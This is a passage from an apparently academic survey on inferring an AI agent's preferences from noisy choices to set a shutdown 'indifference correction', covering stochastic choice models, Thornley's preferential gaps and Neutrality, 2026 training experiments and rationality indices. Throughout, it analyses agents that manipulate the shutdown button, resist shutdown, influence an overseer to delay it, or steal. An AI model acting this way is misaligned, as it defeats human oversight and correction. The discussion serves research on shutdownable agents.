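Blavatskyy's repair divides the difference in utility between the options by the difference in utility between two bounding lotteries. The upper bound is the worst lottery that weakly dominates both options, and the lower bound is the best lottery that both options weakly dominate. For the 90% and 88% gambles, the bounds are the gambles themselves, so the ratio is 0.2/0.2 = 1, its maximum, and the agent can be certain to choose correctly. For the 90% gamble and shutdown, which are worth 9 and 8 on the lottery scale, the bounds are worth 9.8 and 7.2. The ratio is 1/2.6 = 0.38, so the choice can be noisy.

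Blavatskyy fitted both versions to the choices of the 53 people in Hey's experiment, who each faced 100 pairs of lotteries five times. With expected utility, the repaired model fitted significantly better for 22 of them and significantly worse for none. In the repaired model, choice frequencies no longer depend on utility differences alone, so someone who infers a utility difference directly from a choice frequency will overstate small advantages that are easy to see.

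### Drawing an expected utility function at random

The other way to combine expected utility with variable choices is to draw the utility function itself at random. *Random expected utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) shows that an agent's choices fit such a model if and only if they meet four conditions. The first two are regularity, which the random utility model already requires, and continuity in the proportions of a mixture.

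The third condition, linearity, is the counterpart of independence. If we mix every option on a menu with the same lottery in the same proportion, the choice probabilities must stay the same. This condition makes the model easy to distinguish from Blavatskyy's. Suppose an agent picks one option over another 73% of the time, and we then tell it its choice will count only one time in ten. Each expected utility function that might be drawn still ranks the options the same way, so the frequency stays at 73%. In a Fechnerian model with a logistic curve and expected utility, the utility difference shrinks to a tenth and the frequency falls to about 52%.

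The fourth condition, which Gul and Pesendorfer call extremeness, is that the agent never picks a lottery that is a mixture of other options on the menu. A coin toss between two options cannot have a higher expected utility than the better of them. As Ryan explains, the economist Mark Machina argued that some people prefer a mixture to either option on its own, which would violate extremeness.

If all the utility functions agree on which outcomes are better, the agent never picks a dominated lottery. The predicted rate of zero is closer to the 1.5% in Hey's data than the 50% expected from a coin toss. But Blavatskyy regards the prediction as too restrictive, because the model can explain such choices only by adding a chance that the agent's attention lapses.

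In this model, a choice frequency is instead the share of drawn utility functions that favor an option. Suppose every function the agent draws puts success at 10, failure at 0 and shutdown somewhere between. The agent then always picks success over shutdown, however large the difference between them. Its choices between shutdown and gambles give more information about that difference. If it picks a gamble with a 70% chance of success over shutdown 20% of the time, and one with a 90% chance 80% of the time, then it values shutdown at between 7 and 9 in 60% of draws. When the project is certain to succeed, the ideal correction for those draws is between 1 and 3. If the values are spread evenly across that range, a fixed correction of 2 is within the tolerance of 0.25 for only 15% of all draws.

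### One frequency, two attitudes to risk

Adding noise to expected utility can also make a single frequency ambiguous. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2018, consider a gamble with a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60. The alternative is $5 for certain. They use a standard utility function for money,

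u(m) = m^(1 − ω)/(1 − ω),

where a higher ω means greater aversion to risk. (At ω = 1, the function is ln m.) The gamble has the higher expected utility if ω is below 0.19, and the $5 does otherwise.

With logistic noise, the model predicts that more cautious people take the gamble less often up to ω = 0.75, but more often above it, contrary to what one would expect. This happens because a higher ω makes the utility function flatter, so the difference in utility between the options shrinks while the noise stays the same size. As ω grows without limit, the probability of taking the gamble approaches one half.

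If someone takes the gamble 25% of the time, the formula fits with ω at about 0.48 or about 1.2. These values imply very different interval scales. In utility, $5 is 18% of the way from $1 to $60 on the first scale and 49% on the second.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the same reversal eventually occurs for every pair of gambles that more and less cautious people rank differently, if greater caution always favors the same one. This holds for the two utility functions economists most often use to study risk, and for any independent noise of this kind, not only logistic noise. Larger payoffs make the problem worse. Multiplying all the amounts in the example by a large enough number lowers the turning point from 0.75 almost to 0.19, the point of indifference.

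They recommend adding the noise to ω instead of to the utilities. This is a version of random expected utility with a limited set of functions, and under it, more cautious people always take the risky gamble less often. When they reanalyzed an experiment with 253 people, the average estimate of ω was 0.66 with noise on the utilities and 0.75 with noise on ω. For the most cautious participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

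We can also resolve the ambiguity by replacing the $5 with other amounts until the person takes the gamble half the time. In the example, this happens at about $2.90 if ω is 0.48 and about $1.30 if ω is 1.2. At an even split the two expected utilities are equal, however large the noise, so the switching point doesn't depend on the noise as a single frequency does.

### Whether frequencies measure strength of preference

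Dagsvik interprets the frequency with which someone picks one lottery over another as a function of the "distance" between the lotteries' values. This is analogous to perception, where people notice a large difference in weight more reliably than a small one. On this view, choice frequencies measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to the other.

The best argument for using the frequency scale is that choice frequencies can measure preferences between outcomes without involving risk. A lottery scale reflects the agent's attitude to risk as well as the strength of its preferences. For example, the project agent may value shutdown exactly halfway between failure and success but dislike gambling, and so require an 80% chance of success before it gives up a certain shutdown. The frequency scale would then be the better guide to how much the agent cares about each outcome. Even so, the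 correction should use the lottery scale, because the agent's attitude to risk affects whether it manipulates.

The best argument against the view is that frequencies measure how easy it is to tell which option is better. People pick a dominating lottery about 98.5% of the time, even when its advantage is small. If frequency measured strength, their preference for an extra two percentage points of success could be stronger than the project agent's preference for success over shutdown. A defender could reply that frequencies measure strength when the comparisons are equally difficult. This is reasonable, but it requires a separate measure of difficulty, so we cannot tell from frequencies alone how strong a preference is.

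Both sides assume that the variation is a kind of error. Machina's view is that it can be deliberate, in which case a 50–50 split may be exactly what the agent wants. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study models in which the agent's objective is expected utility plus a term that depends on the choice probabilities themselves. Suppose option a is better than b by d, and the agent sets its probability p of picking a to maximize

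p × d − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The last two terms reward variety. The best p satisfies ln(p/(1 − p)) = d, which is the logistic model again. So an agent that makes no mistakes can produce the same frequencies as one that misjudges its options. We can still infer utility differences from the first agent's frequencies, but the unit is the value it places on variety rather than the size of any errors.

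## What an even split of choices means: indifference, conflict or no preference

The lottery method from the previous section finds a gamble that the agent picks half the time and treats the even split as indifference. But an agent can split its choices evenly for other reasons. Suppose it picks shutting down over carrying on in 50 of 100 trials. The two options might have equal utilities, or the agent might draw opposed rankings equally often. The difference in utility might be too small for it to notice. Or it might have no preference at all, and pick one only because it has to. The ideal indifference correction is zero if the utilities are equal, but that could be badly wrong under the other explanations.

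### Four formal descriptions

The models in earlier sections cover the first two explanations. A Fechnerian model represents equal utilities as u(a) = u(b), and a random utility model represents opposed rankings by assigning half the probability to rankings that put shutting down above carrying on.

For differences too small to notice, the formal object is a semiorder, which Duncan Luce introduced in 1956. *The Parametric Closure Problem* (2015) defines it by giving each option a utility and setting one threshold, θ, for all of them. The agent prefers a to b if and only if

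u(a) > u(b) + θ.

Suppose a is better than c by slightly more than θ, and b is halfway between them. The agent prefers a to c but has no preference between a and b, or between b and c. So if a third option splits evenly with both carrying on and shutting down, designers can't conclude that carrying on and shutting down are equally good.

In 1958, Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved which preferences over a finite set of options fit a threshold. The agent must never prefer an option to itself, and two further conditions must hold:

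- If it prefers a to b and c to d, it also prefers a to d or c to b.
- If it prefers a to b and b to c, then for any d, it prefers a to d or d to c.

With infinitely many options, preferences can meet these conditions and still not be representable by one function and a threshold. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) represents some of these preferences with several functions instead.

Having no preference at all means violating completeness. In 1962, Robert Aumann dropped that axiom from expected utility theory and showed that a utility function can still agree with every preference the agent does have. But the function also gives different numbers to options between which the agent has no preference, so a higher number no longer implies a preference. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions. If an agent's preferences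 over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity, there is a set of functions such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if EU(p) ≥ EU(q) by every function in the set.

When one utility function in the set assigns p a higher value than q and another assigns q a higher value than p, the agent has no preference between them. The set is not unique, because adding an average of its members, or changing a member's zero or unit, leaves the preferences the same.

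Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give an example with two utility functions in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. One option scores 9.10 on the first function and 8.88 on the second, and another scores 9.47 and 3.05, so neither option is better on both. A person who has to choose between them may answer differently on different days, and will then look like someone with one utility function and some noise.

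### Improving one option slightly

One way to investigate an even split is to improve one option and ask again. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls such an improvement a sweetening and uses it to define indifference. An agent is indifferent between two options if it has no preference between them and any improvement or worsening of either one creates a preference. If it still has no preference after some such change, it has a "preferential gap". For example, someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

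The table shows how often an agent would pick shutting down after we improve that option by various amounts. The cases of opposed rankings and a set of functions use the two utility functions from the earlier mixture example. The first function assigns 10 to carrying on and 6 to shutting down, and the second assigns 5 to carrying on and 7 to shutting down.

| Explanation for the even split | Improved by 0.1 | By 1 | By 5 |
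|---|---|---|---|
| Equal utilities, no noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal utilities, logistic noise | 52% | 73% | 99% |
| Opposed rankings, drawn equally often | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Equal utilities, with a threshold of 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| A set of two functions, with a random pick when they disagree | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A small improvement reveals indifference only if there is little noise. With logistic noise, an 80% chance of detecting the shift from 50% to 52.5% requires about 3,100 choices. Larger improvements reveal the noisy agent because its choice frequency rises gradually. However, the bottom three rows of the table are identical.

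Improving both options can distinguish an agent with a threshold from one with a set of utility functions. Suppose the agent always picks mint with chips over plain mint, and pistachio with nuts over plain pistachio. By the first of the two conditions above, a threshold agent must then prefer mint with chips to plain pistachio, or pistachio with nuts to plain mint. An agent with neither preference doesn't fit any single scale with one threshold.

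Opposed rankings are harder to distinguish from a set of functions. An agent with two functions might draw one at random, or use both and pick at random when they disagree. Its choice probabilities between any two options are the same either way, even if the options are lotteries. Menus of three options can distinguish the two kinds of agent, as can two choices made with the same draw.

### When the correction is a range

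The ideal correction is +4 under the first function in the example and −2 under the second. Averages of the two functions give the values in between, so an agent described by the whole set has a range of ideal corrections from −2 to +4. As with random draws, at any single value inside the range, a press is better under some functions and worse under others.

Take a correction of +1, and suppose as before that manipulation lowers utility by 0.1 and moves the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9. The agent's options then have these values:

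| Action | By the pro-work function | By the pro-shutdown function |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Prevent a press | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| Cause a press | 7.2 | 7.6 |

When the functions disagree, the agent's choice depends on its decision rule. Benavoli and colleagues describe two such rules. Under the first, the agent rejects an option only if another is better by every function. It can't reject any of these three, so if it picks among them at random, it manipulates two thirds of the time. Under the second, it accepts only options that are best by at least one function, which rules out normal work, so it always manipulates. If weighted averages of the two functions also count, normal work becomes acceptable again, because it is best by the averages that weight them nearly equally.

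A safer rule is to stay with a default unless a change scores higher on every function. If normal work is the default, the agent keeps working, because preventing a press scores lower on one function and causing a press scores lower on the other. The correction then doesn't have to be exact. Any value from −2.25 to 4.25 works, once we include the tolerance of 0.25 from the earlier example. That range includes zero, so this agent would leave the button alone even without a correction. But as Thornley points out, some choices have no obvious default, and an agent whose default plan already blocks the button would have no reason to unblock it.

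A threshold creates a different problem, because the agent can't distinguish options whose values differ by θ or less. Suppose θ is 0.5 and the correction is exactly right, so that normal work is worth 10 and either kind of manipulation is worth 9.9. The agent can't tell these three options apart, and if it picks at random, it again manipulates two thirds of the time. Making both kinds of manipulation worth over 0.5 less than normal work would solve this.

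### Training an agent not to care when it shuts down

Thornley proposes creating preferential gaps on purpose, by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, up to its shutdown. The agent should have no preference between a long trajectory and a short one, however good the long one is. Among trajectories of equal length, it can have almost any preferences, including ones its designers would dislike.

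Outside training, an agent is rarely certain how long it will run. Almost any action leaves some chance of each length, so the agent chooses between lotteries over those lengths. Thornley therefore adds the principle that an agent with no preference among several outcomes will not give anything up to make some of them more likely. If you have no preference among the flavors on an ice cream shop's prize wheel, you won't bribe the owner to bias the spin.

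From these assumptions Thornley proves a condition called Neutrality. Suppose two lotteries give some chance to the same lengths. If the first is better given one of those lengths, and at least as good given each of the others, the agent always picks the first. The probabilities of the lengths make no difference. In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist a shutdown:

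| | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists the shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because 1 is more than 0 and 3 is more than 2.

This argument uses no correction, so it has no correction error. Thornley puts the utilities for different lengths on one scale, so that the agent can accept a loss at one length for a gain at another. But a mistake in that scale can't make resistance attractive if resisting is worse at some length and better at none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resistance uses up resources. One exception is an agent that would take its survival after resisting as evidence of its own power, and so expect to achieve more.

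The weak point is the principle about not paying, which the earlier set of two functions doesn't satisfy. The pro-work function assigns a lower chance of a press a value far above 0.1, so the agent has no preference against paying for it. Any agent with preferential gaps that satisfies independence and continuity will violate the principle in some choices. Thornley's agents therefore have to violate independence, and he gives a case in which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery reverses a neutral agent's preference between them.

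The principle is also less plausible for some agents that choose at random. Thornley defines a preference as a choice the agent would make every time, so an agent that picks a over b 73% of the time has no preference between them. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) defend this definition in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, arguing that someone who preferred A but picked B 30% of the time would be deliberately choosing the worse option, which seems irrational. But the choice need not be deliberate. People who correctly identified the larger of two rectangles only 67% of the time were making mistakes, and they might well have paid for a ruler to avoid them. An agent with opposed rankings would also pay, because it has a preference on each draw.

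Neutrality can make an agent perform badly even when it works as intended. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally, with a 99% chance of running long enough to earn $100 more, or steal $2, with only a 1% chance of doing so. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns more whether the run is short ($2 against $1) or long ($102 against $101). Its expected earnings are $3, compared with $100 for working legally. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal. Thorstad objects that the loss of performance has no upper limit, since a neutral agent ignores its chance of running longer, however much it could achieve in that time. The objection is fair, because retraining may stop the theft, but the agent will still give no weight to being able to finish its work.

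### The 2026 experiments

Cullen and colleagues tested a training method for this in April 2026. The agent faces the same task 32 times without remembering its earlier choices, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. The reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant below 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, i is the number of the current attempt, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long one four times in a row gets a multiplier of 0.81 for choosing it again and 1.23 for switching. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as it can either way.

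In the first experiments, small agents learned to collect coins on grids of up to 25 squares, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. On new grids, agents trained with an ordinary reward almost always chose the same run length, while agents trained with the new reward varied it. The agents with the new reward also collected 74% of the coins available at the length they chose, compared with 64–67% for the others.

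They then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and gave it 100 questions in which it could influence a human overseer to delay its shutdown. Influencing the overseer raised the expected number of coins overall but lowered it at each length. The model did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% after training with an ordinary reward. Choosing at random would give about the same result as the 47%, so this large drop may only mean that the training made the model's answers more random.

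A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a better test on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them on 2,048 questions about tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each question offered a good and a bad result at each of two run lengths. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run with an average probability of 0.995 and Llama with 0.79. On new tasks after training, both were within about 0.01 of an even split, and they almost never chose a bad result.

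The main test used 500 questions of a kind not used in training. In one, the model drafting a mayor's speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend time changing the chances to 30% and 70%, but this lowers the scores to 3 and 8. The expected score still rises from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximizes it would spend the time, while a neutral one would not.

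| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown, before | After | Questions on which influencing was the likeliest answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.30 | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 53% | 0% |

These results are harder to explain as randomness. A model that answered at random, or that preferred a long run half the time and a short run the other half, would give something up for a later shutdown in about half of cases. Both models did so well under half the time. But Neutrality requires a probability of zero, and by Thornley's definition a model that does so with probability 0.30 does not have a preference against influencing its shutdown. The models come close to Neutrality only if they always give their most likely answer.

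Control questions suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen tended to choose influencing shutdown when this raised the score at every length, and split its choices almost evenly when it made no difference to the scores, which is roughly what Neutrality predicts. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so raised every score, so it may simply have learned not to change its shutdown time. All of these were multiple-choice questions about an imagined shutdown, and the answers may not predict how an agent would treat a real one.

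### Whether these agents maximize expected utility after all

The main objection to the proposal is based on a money pump. An agent with no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than it had at the start. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a plan, such as refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

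Critics reply that this in effect makes the agent an expected utility maximizer. Its choices now depend on what it turned down earlier. If we count that history as part of each outcome, the agent can have complete preferences that satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Thornley accepts this, but points out that any agent can be redescribed so that it satisfies the axioms. Even someone who keeps paying to trade in a circle satisfies them if they value that sequence of trades. So we can't use the redescription to predict what an agent will do next. For safety, what matters is whether the agent will give up resources to influence its shutdown, and the answer is the same under either description.

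This reply seems right, although Thornley already concedes part of the critics' point. He argues that in deployment competent agents will choose only between lotteries in which the same lengths are possible, and that their preferences among these will be complete, so they will act like expected utility maximizers that are certain they can't affect when they shut down. An agent with an exact indifference correction acts as if no one will press the shutdown button, so it makes long-term investments even when it will almost certainly shut down before they pay off. Thornley's agents can allow for the chance of an early shutdown if designers set the relative scales of the different lengths to reflect it.

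A utility function over whole histories would not help designers calculate a correction either, because fitting one to the agent's past choices would not reveal the function's values for situations the agent has not yet faced.

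## Measuring how far choices are from transitive

If an agent's choices form a cycle, no utility function fits all of them, but one might come close. Economists have devised several indices to measure how close, most of them originally for studying shoppers' choices. Some also identify a best-fitting ranking or utility function, which designers might use to calculate an indifference correction.

### Four indices applied to two purchases

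A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost less reveals a preference for the first. If the shopper later buys the other bundle when the first would have cost less, the two purchases form a cycle. Cycles can also be longer, and economists call the rule against all of them the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example with two goods:

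| | Prices of the goods | Amounts bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase 1 | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.4, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Purchase 2 | 1.00, 0.50 | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The most widely used index is the efficiency index of the economist Sydney Afriat. A purchase counts as revealing a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the value of e below which every cycle disappears. In the example, purchase 2 reveals no preference once e is below 0.8, so the index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

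Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), instead calculate how much a trader could make from the cycle. The trader buys each bundle at the prices that make it cheaper, for 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.30, and sells both to the shopper for 2.00. The money-pump index is the profit as a share of the shopper's spending, here 0.70/2.00 = 35%. For a cycle of any length, it is

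Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ,

where xₖ is the bundle bought at prices pₖ, and the bundle after the last is the first.

Houtman and Maks's 1985 index is the size of the largest subset of the observed choices that contains no cycle. In this example, it is one purchase out of two.

Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015), propose the swaps index. Under a given ranking, each choice needs one swap for every option on the menu that ranks above the chosen one. The index is the lowest average number of swaps per choice that any ranking gives. If we treat the two bundles as the only options, either ranking needs one swap in two choices, so the index is 0.5.

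### Which indices also return a preference

Polisson and Quah (2024) explain in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* that if Afriat's index is 0.8, some continuous, strictly increasing utility function ranks every bundle the shopper bought at least as high as any bundle more than about 20% cheaper. This function is only ordinal, so it is not unique.

Researchers often describe a shopper with an index of 0.8 as wasting 20% of their income. Echenique objects that the shopper in the example could have bought the same bundles for 35% less. The index can also miss large differences in how stable people's preferences are. In another of Echenique's examples, Alice follows one preference in nine periods out of ten and a very different one in the tenth, while Bob alternates between the two. Both have an index of 0.8 because the same pair of conflicting purchases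 determines it. Houtman and Maks's index distinguishes them because nine of Alice's ten purchases are consistent with one another, but only five of Bob's are.

Houtman and Maks's index does not use prices, so it suits choices of any kind. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024), which concerns survey design, adopts the index partly because it does not require shrinking a budget. The index returns a ranking that fits the largest consistent set of choices, but there may be several such sets. If an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, once each, discarding any one of the three choices restores consistency, so the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are tied.

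When every menu is a pair, the swaps index equals the share of choices that Houtman and Maks would discard, because at most one option can rank above the chosen one. With larger menus, the two can differ. Suppose an agent makes 200 choices and only one of them, from a menu of five, conflicts with its ranking. Houtman and Maks would discard one choice in 200 whether the agent picked the second-best option or the worst. The swaps index is 1/200 in the first case and 4/200 in the second.

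Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the best ranking by the swaps index is unique for almost all data, since ties require exactly balanced frequencies. They also show that it is the agent's true ranking when, for every pair of options, the agent picks the better one more often than the worse one across all menus that contain both, and the data cover every menu. An agent with one utility function and independent noise meets the first condition, and so does one that occasionally slips and picks at random. An agent that overlooks some of its options may not, because it may rarely notice a good one. Lu (2023) extends the result to shoppers, under a similar condition.

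A measure related to the money-pump index returns a utility function, whereas the index itself does not return a ranking. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, calculate the most a trader could make from all of a shopper's purchases together. They define the value of a purchase as the utility of the bundle minus its cost. The trader's maximum profit equals the smallest total value the shopper could have wasted, where the minimum is taken over all well-behaved utility functions. The function that achieves this minimum measures utility in money, so the sizes of differences in utility are meaningful. If the shopper's only mistake is to misperceive prices in certain ways, such as by relying on last week's, this function converges to the shopper's true utility function as the data grow.

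This method assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the shopper. Polisson and Quah describe someone who buys one unit of each of two goods when both are priced at 1, and two units of each when both are priced at 2. Swapping the two bundles would have cut the total from 10 to 8. But the person may want more food during a festival, and these purchases break no axiom. The method also needs prices, and an agent's choices about shutdown usually don't involve any.

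### Splitting comparisons into a utility part and a cyclic part

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2010) describes HodgeRank, a way to get utility differences from pairwise choices without prices. It starts with a number for each pair of options that measures how strongly the agent favors one over the other, such as the log-odds Y(i,j) of picking i over j. If the logistic model is exactly right, Y(i,j) = u(i) − u(j), so the log-odds add up to zero around any loop of options. Similarly, if nobody can profit by changing dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars, the logarithms of the three exchange rates add up to zero.

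When the log-odds do not add up to zero, HodgeRank finds the utilities that minimize

Σ w(i,j) × (u(i) − u(j) − Y(i,j))²,

where the sum runs over all pairs and w(i,j) is the number of times the agent compared i with j. Whatever these utilities leave unexplained is purely cyclic, which means that the amounts for and against each option cancel out. The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original log-odds. If the agent has compared every pair equally often, the solution is an average over all n options:

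u(i) = (1/n) Σ Y(i,j).

Take an agent with log-odds of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A. It makes these choices 73%, 73% and 60% of the time, so its majority preferences form a cycle and no Fechnerian model fits. The three probabilities add up to 2.06, which is above the limit of 2 for a random utility model, so that doesn't fit either. HodgeRank gives

u(A) = (0 + 1 − 0.4)/3 = 0.2

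u(B) = (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0

u(C) = (0.4 − 1 + 0)/3 = −0.2.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Utility part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C over A | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The log-odds add up to 2.4 around the cycle, and the cyclic part of each comparison is a third of this, or 0.8. The squares add up to 0.24 for the utility part and 1.92 for the cyclic part, so the utilities account for only 11% of the total. Jiang and colleagues recommend always reporting the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They say that if it is large, there may be no reasonable ranking to find.

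The fitted utilities are unique up to an added constant, as long as the comparisons link all the options. But other reasonable methods of calculation can give different answers. For example, the difference between A and C is −0.4 when compared directly, but 1 + 1 = 2 when calculated through B. The fitted difference is 0.4, an average that gives the direct comparison twice the weight of the route through B.

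That weighting depends on how many questions the designers ask about each pair. If they ask four times as many about A and C as about each other pair, the fitted difference becomes −0.13, which ranks C above A. Adding a fourth option can also change the result, even if the agent prefers A and C to it equally strongly. With all pairs weighted equally, the fitted difference between A and C then falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

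The choice of squared errors matters too. The 2008 version of the paper also covers minimizing the sum of absolute errors, which is less sensitive to outliers. In this example, the smallest possible sum is 2.4, which can be achieved with any difference between A and C from −0.4 to 2.0.

If the agent has not compared every pair, checking triangles of comparisons may miss some longer cycles. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six options in which the numbers add up to zero around every triangle but not around the loop through all six. When the data include every pair, checking the triangles is enough.

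Cycles may also occur only among options of similar value. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Only the ranking between the two groups is then reliable, and an indifference correction needs the rankings within them.

### A correction for a cyclic agent

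In a shutdown example, A could be carrying on, C shutting down and B a third option, such as pausing to wait for instructions. For simplicity, we treat log-odds as the agent's utility scale, although the lottery scale may differ. The correction is the value of A minus the value of C, so the three estimates give corrections of −0.4, 2.0 and 0.4. The first would make shutting down less attractive, and the other two would make it more attractive.

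In the running example, the agent manipulates its programmers if the correction error is above 0.25. If the agent compares carrying on and shutting down directly, a correction of 0.4 has an error of 0.8 and a correction of 2.0 has an error of 2.4.

The designers could use the direct comparison between A and C, since that is the choice the agent will face, but this would balance only that pair. With a correction of −0.4, the agent picks A and C equally often, but it still favors A over B by 1 and now favors B over C by 1.4. It therefore has a reason to turn a shutdown into a pause, and then the pause into normal work, if it can.

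No other correction solves this. Adding an amount to C raises the log-odds of C over A and lowers the log-odds of B over C by the same amount, so the total around the cycle is still 2.4. Adjusting A or B also leaves the total unchanged. However the designers adjust the three options, at least one of the three preferences will have log-odds of 0.8 or more, which is over three times the tolerance.

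### Few cycles and small cycles

Counting an agent's cycles is easier than measuring their strength, but the count can be misleading. Ten options form 120 groups of three. Suppose one agent has a single strong cycle among three of these options, and its other choices fit a utility scale on which those three are tied. A second agent is almost indifferent between all ten, but its slight preferences form as many cycles as possible. The second agent has the higher count, even though its cycles are all weak.

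| | One strong cycle | Many weak cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of three that form a cycle | 1 of 120 | 40 of 120 |
| Choice probability within a cycle | 95% | 51% |
| Largest cyclic part of any comparison | 3 | 0.06 |

The first agent is transitive in more than 99% of groups, but the cyclic part of its preferences is twelve times the tolerance of 0.25. The second agent's cycles are too small to matter in the example. Buchanan and Foster found that most of their language models were transitive in over 95% of tests, but an agent can be transitive in nearly every test and still have large cycles, so that result does not show how large the remaining cycles were.

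Noise alone can produce many cycles. An agent that is indifferent between three options and chooses once from each pair, at random, will give cyclic answers a quarter of the time.

Shoppers' choices seem to contain many small cycles. Echenique and colleagues studied the food purchases of 494 American households over two years and found cycles in 396 of them, or 80%. But the typical money-pump index was only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month, and errors in the recorded prices could explain violations of that size. Measuring every cycle was hard because they divided the data into 26 periods, which allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) prove that computing the average index over all of a household's cycles is intractable for large datasets. They propose using the largest and smallest values instead, which a computer can find quickly.

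Two measures of size can also disagree about the same cycle. Afriat's index depends on the cycle's weakest link, while the money-pump index adds up all the links. Echenique and colleagues show this with a cycle of three purchases. In one version, the shopper spends 0.10, 0.10 and 1.00. The next bundle in the cycle would have cost the same on the first two occasions but only 0.01 on the third. Shrinking the budgets by any amount breaks the cycle, so Afriat's index is 1, the score of a perfectly consistent shopper. The money-pump index is 0.99/1.20, or 83%.

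The swaps index has a different weakness with noisy agents. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* points out that it is largely insensitive to violations of stochastic transitivity and is best suited to choices without randomness. For example, the best ranking for our cyclic agent is ABC, which conflicts with 27%, 27% and 60% of its choices in the three pairs, giving an index of 0.38. An agent that follows the logistic model perfectly, with utilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, has no cycles but gets a worse index, 0.43, because its choices are noisier.

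### The nearest ranking

Another approach is to define a distance between preferences and look for the nearest ranking. The standard measure, from John Kemeny, counts the pairs on which two rankings disagree. For the cyclic agent, the nearest ranking is ABC, which reverses its weakest majority, C over A. HodgeRank gives the same order here, but Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem that, when the data are complete, the two methods can give completely different orders, except that the top option by either method always ranks above the bottom option by the other. Computing Kemeny's ranking is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly for every large set of options.

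Given enough data, Kemeny's distance can be used to recover a true preference from noisy choices. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) suppose that an agent chooses between randomly selected pairs of options and, more than half the time, picks the one it prefers. Under some technical conditions, the preference closest to the agent's choices converges to its true preference as the number of choices grows. The experimenter does not need to know how often the agent makes mistakes.

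A more cautious method keeps only the preferences that cycles do not affect. Apesteguia and Ballester describe Hiroki Nishimura's "transitive core", which ranks x above y only if x does at least as well as y in comparisons with every other option. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D, the core ranks A, B and C above D but does not rank them against one another. If carrying on and shutting down belong to the same cycle, the core may contain no preference between them.

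The opposite problem arises when an agent's preferences are transitive but incomplete. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, look for the nearest complete preference. They object to Kemeny's distance because it weights every disagreement equally. With five options, exchanging the top two changes the agent's choice from eight menus, while exchanging the bottom two changes it from only one. To define their own distance, they compare the best options under each preference on every menu and add up the differences.

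With finitely many options, an incomplete preference always has a nearest complete preference, and may have more than one. Each nearest preference keeps every strict preference and indifference the agent already has, and fills the gaps with as many ties as possible. One can find it by comparing the possible completions on an index based on counting, for each option, the options it is at least as good as.

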